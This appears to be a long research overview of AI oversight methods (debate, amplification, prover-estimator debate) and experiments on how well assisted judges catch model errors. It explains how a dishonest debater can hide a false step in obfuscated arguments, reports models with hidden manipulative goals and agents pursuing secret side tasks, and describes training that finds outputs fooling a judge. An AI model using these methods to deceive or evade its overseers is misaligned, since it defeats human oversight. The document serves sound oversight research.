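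Alice concedes the copying, because the judge can read the three lines of code, but claims that the logging library strips out tokens before it stores anything. Bob replies that the library does this only from version 4 onwards and that the payment service runs version 3. The judge looks up the version, finds that it is 3, and decides for Bob. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a code change that also comes down to the version of a library.

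The judge has read only a few lines of code and one version number, and relied on Bob to point them out. If the service had been running version 4, Alice would have won. The judge would have learned that this objection failed and that Bob, who wanted to win, had apparently found no better one. This should reassure the judge only as far as Bob is good at finding flaws, because nobody has checked the rest of the forty functions.

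Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a dispute may depend on technical terms the judge doesn't know. They suggest a majority vote among several judges, or choosing people who prove good at judging. They also want a debater to be able to win by showing that the question can't be settled in the time available, since an honest "we don't know" does no harm, while a successful lie could be disastrous.

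### What perfect players could settle

Irving and colleagues made the case for debate more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which questions such a judge could decide with different kinds of help.

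| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can decide | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer by itself | P |
| One model offers a solution | Those where it can check a solution | NP |
| One model makes a claim and another replies once | Those that ask whether some claim has no good reply | Σ₂P |
| Two models debate for a polynomial number of turns | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

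PSPACE includes problems that would take an exponential number of steps to work through, such as finding perfect play in many board games. The theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, optimal play in a debate gives the right answer with a suitable polynomial-time judge.

Counting primes shows how this can work. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and they have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice has to split it again, and after about twenty rounds she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts and test that number. A dispute over how many primes have up to a thousand digits would take about 3,300 rounds, although no computer could go through all the numbers in that range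 one by one.

However, Bob has to know which half contains the error. The theorem assumes that he has unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues stress that the theorem is only an analogy and that they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems, judged by other people. They found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to the original statement. With models, a saved copy of the debater could answer these questions.

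They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a long argument that contains a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false.

RSA-2048, a number from the RSA factoring challenge, is a simple example. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors up to its square root into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. One of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might learn to distrust this argument, because it replaces an easy question with a notoriously hard one. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

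They also give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither side can decide and that is about 50% likely to be true. She then asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, and nobody can tell which. She can then defend each assertion with another undecidable statement, using a slightly different pair that splits a true claim into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After seven rounds she has 128 steps, exactly one of which is false, so each step is 99.2% likely to be true even though her conclusion is certainly false.

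So even very high confidence in each step can't settle whether the conclusion is true. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, needs all of them, and each is 99% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If exactly one step in a hundred-step argument is false, and it could equally be any of them, each step is 99% likely to be true but the argument gives its conclusion no support. If the steps are either all true or all false, with the same 99% probability for each, the whole argument is 99% likely to hold. A judge who knows only the probability of each step can't tell these cases apart. Even if the steps are independent, each must be about 99.9% likely for the whole argument to be 90% likely. One honest physics argument already had about thirty steps when less than half of it was written out, and the widest disagreement over any bottom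 step was between nearly 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Spot checks don't help much when only one of an argument's hundred steps is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 95 to have a 95% chance.

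The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about any long and correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges should trust an argument only if random checks would reveal an error whenever its conclusion was false. The argument therefore has to be short, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

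A debater could recognise that a conclusion is false without being able to identify which step is wrong, because a lot of expert knowledge, like that of Wei Dai's translator, can't be fully written down. Similarly, a strong model trained on millions of code changes may detect that a change is dangerous without being able to explain fully why.

### Decomposition has the same weakness

Amplification depends on the same kind of argument. Irving and colleagues note that PSPACE can be defined either by long games between two players or by repeatedly splitting problems into parts. They expect debate and amplification to be about equally powerful in theory.

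In amplification, an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose Amp(M) splits "is this output acceptable?" into a hundred sub-questions, and for each one a copy of M gives a 99% probability that there is no problem. The person combining the answers faces the same uncertainty as the judge of a hundred-step argument. Voting doesn't help, because all the copies lack the same knowledge. There may be no way to tell a good split from a bad one without working through the whole tree, a point that comes up in Barnes and Christiano's discussion with readers.

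A careful, honest person might choose such a split by accident, but a dishonest debater has a reason to look for one.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to have a debater write out the complete argument instead of exploring a single path. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that does this, called doubly-efficient debate. The debater writes the argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, and the opponent can point to a false step, so the person has to judge only a few of them.

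The theorem applies to tasks that can be written as instructions that occasionally call for human judgement. The debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even when limited to strategies that run in polynomial time. Bob no longer needs unlimited computing power, because no part of the argument is too hard for him to check.

The drawback is that the arguments become long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a programmer submitting a code change would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen explains in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that a version people can judge may be too long for the AI to write out, although the AI's own reasoning is quite short. If the human version grew as the cube of the AI's version, for example, a thousand steps would become a billion. The theorem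 also defines the person's judgement of each step as correct.

### Putting odds on the steps

Prover-estimator debate goes back to exploring one path, but Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false sub-claims. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the sub-claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's rewards depend on the size of Bob's errors, and she gains only if she is right about their direction.

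Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, but nobody can find it. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The main claim then fails, although each sub-claim is still 90% likely to be true. Because Alice can't locate the flaw either, whichever sub-claim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same thing again one level down, he is off by at most about one point, so she gains little from the flaw.

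But a dishonest Bob could use the same trick on an honest Alice. If she defends a true conclusion with a hundred steps, he can again claim that exactly one is false. His estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point, but he has rejected a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

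Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would require a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4, but the conclusion is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all of n steps, ρ is n. The original preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each sub-claim instead.

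The corrected theorem has two parts, where d is the number of levels in the argument:

- An honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims and has a stable argument has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob, with somewhat more computing power, who can hold her average payoff to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. This holds even if her arguments are unstable.

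With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 0.0023 plus the error term. If we set the theorem's tolerance to 1%, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly in the equilibrium where she commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. But in this example, answerable and stable arguments must each be available for all but one question in 25,600.

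This guarantee is weak for adversarial training because it is an average over questions, so the wrong answers could all concern the rare outputs that the adversary was looking for. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him some other way. The bound on his size also grows quickly with the number of sub-claims at each level, and going from five to ten multiplies it by more than 65,000.

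Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced the average with a guarantee for each question. In their protocol, Alice also states which of her sub-claims are true. Bob works out ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in them, and she loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, weighting his choice by how much the conclusion depends on each, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Alice's claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of picking another false one, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

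With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 200 runs expose it about 96% of the time. Each run takes at most one human judgement. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking the whole bottom level would take 970,299 judgements. Honesty is also each player's best strategy, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people for judgements, without knowing how they reach them. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements to find a flaw in such an argument. Better rules for debate therefore can't overcome instability unless they use something besides a person's answers.

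### Whether acceptability is stable

The claim that an output is acceptable usually requires every part of it to be harmless. For the payment service, that means forty sub-claims, and an error in any one of them can change the verdict. Here is how this compares with some other ways of arguing for a change:

| Argument for accepting the change | ρ |
|---|---|
| Most evidence supports it, and two thirds of the evidence does | 4 |
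| All forty functions are harmless | 40 |
| All forty functions and all 780 pairs of them are harmless | 820 |
| At least one of three safeguards would prevent the harm, and all three work | 1 |
| The same holds for ten kinds of harm, each with its own three safeguards | 10 |

When ρ equals the number of sub-claims, debate takes as much work as checking them all. The argument that a change is *un*acceptable because function 17 leaks tokens is much easier to make, since it depends on a single sub-claim and ρ is therefore 1. Debate can thus confirm that a bad output is bad with little work if one debater knows where the flaw is, but it takes much more work to confirm that a good output is good.

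Under the stability rules, an honest defender of the forty-function change would lose unless the limit on ρ were at least 40. That would be a wrong rejection, which is safer than a wrong acceptance. But an overseer that rejects nearly everything is useless for training, and Hubinger's fourth condition requires a good model that the overseer can be confident about.

People also make mistakes when they check a model's claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for this in a protocol where one person questions one model. The person accepts the model's claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after a single failure. If the task limits how often a check passes a false claim, the chance of ever accepting one stays below a chosen level, whatever the model does. But each extra check adds to the risk of rejecting a true claim by mistake.

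Suppose the person checks one of the forty functions at random each time and never misses a harmful one. If only one function is harmful, the person needs 119 checks to bring the chance of a wrong acceptance below 5%. If the person also mistakes a harmless function for a harmful one 1% of the time, a harmless change passes all 119 checks only 30% of the time. Checking each function once would be better, because it would catch the harmful one for certain and let a harmless change through 67% of the time.

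*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, describes how a single model can prove the results of computations that consult human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, these proofs work if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, or if the answers have a particular algebraic structure. The first condition is a stricter form of stability, and there is no obvious reason why human judgements would meet the second.

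A better option may be to make outputs easier to defend. If the diagnostics code can't read tokens, the uploader can't reach outside addresses, and a filter removes tokens from outgoing data, a judge who is wrong about one safeguard can still be right that the tokens are safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that, for code, Alice should supply enough tests that the verdict doesn't depend on any one of them. They also suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the sub-claims that require human judgement.

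None of this makes it easier to argue that a model will *always* behave acceptably, because a single input that leads to unacceptable behaviour would disprove that claim.

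## How accurate assisted judges are in experiments

The theorems on debate assume judges who never make mistakes and players who are good at finding mistakes. Experiments show how accurately people and current models judge with help. In the experiments described here, nobody trained the judged model against its judge, so it had no chance to learn which errors the judge would miss.

### Judges who know less than the model

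To score a judge, an experimenter needs to know the right answers, but oversight matters most where nobody knows them. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this that became known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task as reliably as they can, without help from the experts, who only mark the results. In Cotra's example, people without medical training have to get sound medical advice out of a language model trained on both good research and a lot of nonsense.

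In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with answer keys in place of the experts. One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, and another answered 100 questions, with a five-minute limit, about stories that take at least 15 minutes to read. Both groups could chat with a language model that made frequent mistakes. With its help, they were about ten percentage points more accurate than the model alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been without it.

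Each group had only five members, and the researchers excluded one from each. Those two had scored 84% and 89% alone, while the others in their groups scored 57% and 49%. Excluding them was reasonable, because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model. But the result therefore comes from only eight people, and it applies only to judges whose assistant knows things they don't.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out errors in summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without. They were also 50% more likely to find the planted flaw in summaries written to mislead. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. The 50% figures don't measure how often people's final verdicts were right,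 and someone with a longer list of objections may also reject more good summaries.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code with a critic called CriticGPT. People did better with CriticGPT than without it, but according to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, they did no better than CriticGPT alone. Bowman's participants achieved human-AI complementarity, where a team does better than either of its members alone, but CriticGPT's users did not.

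### Why hidden evidence favoured debate

Experiments on debate in 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. Teams led by Julian Michael in 2023 and Akbir Khan in 2024 had judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where no one opposes the model's answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak model judges on mathematics, code and logic in 2024 and found smaller gains. The advantage on stories also shrank when the judge could read the story. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

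Suppose a judge must decide whether a captain knew his ship would sink, and the only clue is one sentence on the ninth page of the story. A judge who can't see the story needs someone to quote that sentence. In a debate, the debater with the right answer has good reason to quote it. But a consultant is the judge's only source, and one who is defending the wrong answer has good reason to leave it out. A judge who has the story can look for the sentence directly.

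*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, tested how well three model judges could find claims that their source documents didn't support, with and without access to those documents. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it passes, so guessing gives 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Access to the documents made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with all of it. A debater who quotes the right few sentences may therefore supply most of what the judge lacks.

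The comparison with consultancy can also exaggerate the value of debate. If the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant may choose its answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge will be too. Debate that leads to the right verdict in 70% of cases would then be 20 percentage points more accurate than the first form of consultancy but 5 points less accurate than the second.

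These results are still somewhat relevant to the payment service. Its reviewer has access to all forty functions but may not have time to read them, so a critic that points to function 17 helps in much the same way as a debater who quotes the ninth page. The story experiments are informative about flaws that somebody can show by pointing to a few lines, but much less so about a judge who has read everything and still can't work out what it means as a whole.

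### Showing people evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help human judges. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people working without it were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%.

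The checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right on 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using the human majority's judgement on those sentences and the checker's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. The 10.8-point gain on the low-confidence sentences adds only 1.6 points overall because they are about 15% of the total.

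Nine groups of people then saw different parts of the checker's output, while a tenth worked alone. The only help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 hard sentences was a list of search results with quotations the checker had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Differences in accuracy between the sentences the checker had judged correctly and those it had judged wrongly explain this result.

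| What people saw | Accuracy where the checker was right | Accuracy where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Over-reliance means trusting an assistant when it is wrong, and so making errors the judge would otherwise have avoided. People who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict gained the most accuracy when the checker was right and lost the most when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who saw only quotations had to decide for themselves what the quotations proved. The quotations may also have been sound even where the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. The two opposed outputs, which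 amount to a one-round debate, prevented over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored them.

When people were shown quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because the people with quotations worked in a later round than the unaided ones. In a still later round with the same pool of people, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate on the hard sentences than giving them no help. Help that suits beginners can evidently hold back experienced judges, so a test on newly recruited people may not predict how a professional review team would do.

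### What an average can hide

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets, which range from trivia and logic puzzles to deceptive messages and unsafe instructions to robots. For each item and each kind of help, three people answered and the most common answer counted. The researchers chose tasks on which a trial model scored below 70%, so the tasks are harder than average. This excluded several tests of AI sabotage, on which models already got nearly everything right.

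People worked either alone or with one of two kinds of help:

- Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. They appeared in random order, without any sign of which one the model preferred.
- Gemini split the question into sub-questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the others to the person. The person could change any of the answers.

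Overall human accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the sub-questions. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%. But Shi and colleagues found that on items Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help. On items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. On items the models got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's.

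It's easier to see how these changes fit together if we convert the Sonnet figures to a set of 1,000 items.

| Items | Right without help | Right with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 653 that Sonnet gets right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 that Sonnet gets wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With help, people gave 48 more correct answers on questions Sonnet got right and 56 fewer on questions it got wrong. Their total number of correct answers fell by only eight, but they caught little more than half as many of Sonnet's errors as they did without help.

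The effect on the average depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If w is the share of items it gets wrong, Sonnet's help changes human accuracy by

7.3 × (1 − w) − 16.1 × w

percentage points. This is zero when w is about 31%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, so its help did slightly more harm than good. For Gemini the break-even point is about 44%. It was wrong on about 37%, so people gained a little from its help.

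In adversarial training, w will probably be higher than on ordinary items, because the adversary looks for bad outputs that get past the overseer, and many of those will be outputs the assistant misjudges. If the assistant is wrong on 80% of what the adversary finds, the formula gives a loss of 11.4 points with Sonnet's candidates and 9.2 with Gemini's sub-questions. The actual losses may be larger, because these figures are based on people spotting the assistant's errors as well as they did before, and an adversary would also prefer outputs that fool people.

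The lost corrections were valuable because people and models tend to make different mistakes. Anyone who could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided people would have been right on 78.0% of the items. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate than people overall. These results suggest that a less accurate judge with different weaknesses can correct some of the errors that voting among copies of a model can't remove because the copies share them.

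Nobody has found a dependable way to choose between a model's verdict and a human's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two. One difficulty is that a model can be confidently wrong. On some unsafe instructions, all five of a model's sampled answers agreed on the wrong verdict, so a rule based on agreement kept that verdict even though the human answers were right.

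### How people came to follow the assistant

In one item, a user asked an AI system which of two statements about a health risk applied to their demographic group. The system picked an answer that made sense only if the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. All three people who judged the item without AI help called this reply deceptive. Sonnet gave a 95% probability that the reply was honest, and its candidates included both the honest and the deceptive reading. Two of the three people who saw these candidates judged the reply honest, even though they couldn't see which reading Sonnet had rated more likely.

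People who picked from the list often deferred to Sonnet's favourite answer. When that answer was wrong and another of Sonnet's candidates was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset, and 16% of the time in a dataset about which of two replies a user had preferred. Listing the candidates in random order and hiding Sonnet's confidence were meant to prevent this. Perhaps Sonnet gave more persuasive reasons for its favourite.

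Gemini's sub-questions could be just as leading. In one comparison of two replies, three unaided people preferred the first, as the original user had. One of Gemini's sub-questions was which reply offered "more empathetic and detailed validation". Gemini filled in the second reply as the answer, and also as the better reply overall. All three people who had its help chose the second reply, and they took longer than the unaided people. A supervisor would have seen them working carefully through the questions, even though these mostly restated Gemini's opinion.

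In amplification, the person or a model of them decides what to ask, but here the assistant chose the questions and answered most of them. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the sub-answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Splitting a question can also lose what it was meant to find out. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which sub-questions failed completely at detecting deception, because they brought out the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. Wei Dai had predicted this kind of loss.

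Following the assistant helps when the assistant is good at the task. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 120 questions about bias and fairness, which drew on legislation and medical sources, and both raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On the held-out test questions, people scored 38% alone, 69% with candidate answers from Sonnet and 72% with sub-questions from Gemini. Sonnet scored 84.5% by itself and Gemini 72%, so people would have done at least as well by copying the model. On factual questions that call for web searches, Sonnet's candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistants couldn't search the web, and people may have accepted an answer from the model's memory instead of looking it up, though the researchers don't know who used the internet.

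Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. Different people worked under each condition, in separate studies over a month, and no record shows that they were assigned at random, so some of the differences could come from the people. The results also depended on how the researchers processed the answers. Their software at first discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers about cultural knowledge because of how people had typed them. This fault, which the researchers found and corrected, had produced most of the apparent advantage of sub-questions on that dataset. Still, accuracy on the model's mistakes fell by about 15 points with both kinds of help, which fits what Jain and colleagues had found when people saw a verdict and its reasoning.

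### When a critic helps a model judge

Training a model takes far more judgements than people can give, so developers often use another model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps such a judge when no evidence is hidden. A strong model solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, and a weaker model had to decide whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, the strong model also acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The consultancy condition had no critic. No model had to defend a position it hadn't chosen.

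If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them will be 70% accurate without catching a single error. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. This judge would score 82 out of 100 on the correct solutions and 0 on the incorrect ones, for an average of 41.

The critic improved three of the five pairings. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts that the judge reached by its own reasoning, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

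| Strong model / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

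In the three pairings that gained accuracy, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic-judge gap is how much better the critic is at this than a judge that sees only the solution. The judges in these pairings also checked the critic's objections, for example by working through an input that, according to the critic, would make the program fail. In the other two pairings, the gap was close to zero, so the critic had nothing useful to pass on. The judges in those pairings mostly summarised the critic's comments, and checked less than they had without a critic.

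Whether a pairing gains depends on whether the critic checks solutions better than the judge does. The gains can't be explained by the strong models being better at checking solutions than at finding them. All of them were, solving between 60% and 74% of the problems and judging between 76% and 91% of solutions correctly, but this was equally true in the pairings that gained nothing.

Where debate helped, wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while wrong rejections stayed about the same. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, since a wrong acceptance rewards a bad output. A consultant's defence made judges more likely to approve both good and bad solutions, while the critic gave them specific reasons to reject the bad ones. Critics mostly erred by approving bad solutions and rarely invented flaws in good ones.

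Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. These tasks suit a single objection, because a program that fails on one valid input is wrong whatever its defender adds, although in theory debate gets its power from long exchanges. On code, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain, so the gain didn't come only from using more computation.

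The size of the gain is uncertain, because the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge was given a simpler prompt. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them, so the experiment can't show whether a better critic would be enough for a judge that doesn't check. The pairings that gained were also the most capable ones.

In those pairings, the judges ended up within about three points of their critics. As with CriticGPT, help brought the judge roughly to the assistant's level, but not clearly beyond it. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between critic and judge before relying on a critic. For adversarial training, developers would have to measure that gap on the outputs the adversary finds. It may be much smaller there, especially if the critic is a copy of the model that produced those outputs.

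### Tests of acceptability

Most of this evidence concerns whether an answer is correct, whereas adversarial training requires judging whether an output is acceptable. A program that fails on an unusual input because of an honest mistake is incorrect but acceptable. The change to the payment service is unacceptable because it steals credentials, but it also adds the crash diagnostics the user asked for, so it would count as correct under an answer key that tested only the diagnostics.

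Judges assessed only correctness in Bowman's exam and story questions, the debates about stories, Jain's fact-checks, Elasky's programs and puzzles, and the search for bugs with CriticGPT. The misleading summaries that Saunders and colleagues used are a little closer to unacceptable behaviour, because someone wrote them to deceive, but judges still only had to find errors.

Three of the eight datasets in Shi and colleagues' study do test acceptability, and they contain 1,210 of its 3,957 items. The others ask about facts, reasoning, fairness or which reply a user liked better. These are the results for the three, on the items kept for testing:

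| What people judged | Alone | With Sonnet's candidates | With Gemini's sub-questions | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot carry out this task? | 85% | 83% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Is the AI system's last message deceptive? | 47% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Did an AI agent secretly pursue a harmful side task? | About 61% | 66% | 72% | 69% | 72% |

The robot figures, which look almost unchanged, combine safe and unsafe plans. On detailed plans, accuracy rose for safe ones, but wrong acceptances of unsafe ones increased from 10.3% to 18.8% with Sonnet's candidates and to 15.1% with Gemini's sub-questions. The models' own tendencies would explain this. Among tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, unaided people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that people accepted. People who move towards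 Sonnet's opinion will refuse fewer safe tasks and accept more unsafe ones.

One weakness of the robot comparison is that only 11 people judged the tasks without help, compared with 21 who had Sonnet's candidates and 43 who had Gemini's sub-questions. Those 11 averaged about 175 judgements each, so a few unusually cautious people among them could make the unaided group look better than people in general.

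On deception, neither people nor models did better than chance, with or without help. Critics can't help a judge much if they are no better at the task themselves. The results on hidden side tasks are more encouraging, and that dataset is the closest to what an overseer in adversarial training has to do. People improved with both kinds of help and came close to the models' accuracy. But the dataset has only 106 transcripts, so the differences could be due to chance, and at least one of its labels seems doubtful. That transcript is labelled innocent although the agent sent out data it shouldn't have, apparently because the label records whether the side task succeeded.

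*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can withstand a model that is trying to mislead them. In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions in conversation with a model, such as whom to hire or how much access to give a coding agent. In half of the conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards the weaker candidate. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time. That fell to 30.4% when a second, weaker model read the conversation and sent the user private warnings.

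The warnings helped even though the model that wrote them was weaker than the one it monitored. It only had to detect manipulation, which didn't require identifying the best candidate. The warnings were least effective in the hiring conversations, where the reduction of 19 points wasn't statistically significant and the weaker model often mistook honest discussion of the candidates for manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues measured what people decided, so we can't infer from their results how well those people could have judged the stronger model's conduct.

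Because of false alarms, people talking to an honest model made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when the second model was present. In a thousand conversations of which ten involved a hidden goal, the warnings would prevent between three and four bad decisions and cause about 85. An overseer in adversarial training could tolerate more false alarms, because an adversary that searches for bad behaviour sends the overseer a much higher share of bad outputs than everyday use does.

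## What happens when the model is trained against its judge or outgrows it

The experiments with assisted judges did not use models trained to produce outputs those judges would approve. In training, developers reward a model for whatever its judge approves, so the model learns to produce more of it, including bad outputs that the judge approves by mistake. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test therefore overstates how reliable it will be in training.

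### How training finds a judge's errors

Suppose a model produces 600 good outputs and 400 bad ones, and the judge judges 90% of each correctly. It passes 540 good outputs and 40 bad ones. Developers then train the model to produce only outputs like those that passed. If this works perfectly, 93% of the new outputs are good, up from 60%, so even a flawed judge has improved the model a lot. But the other 7% are all bad outputs of the kind the judge misses. The judge used to catch 90% of the bad outputs and now catches none, although its overall accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%.

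Further training can undo the improvement, because the judge now scores the remaining bad outputs as highly as the good ones. When the model can't solve a question, it is rewarded only for wrong answers that fool the judge. If each wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reinforcement learning samples many attempts and reinforces those that score well. A model that learns a trick on hard questions may also use it on questions it could have answered properly.

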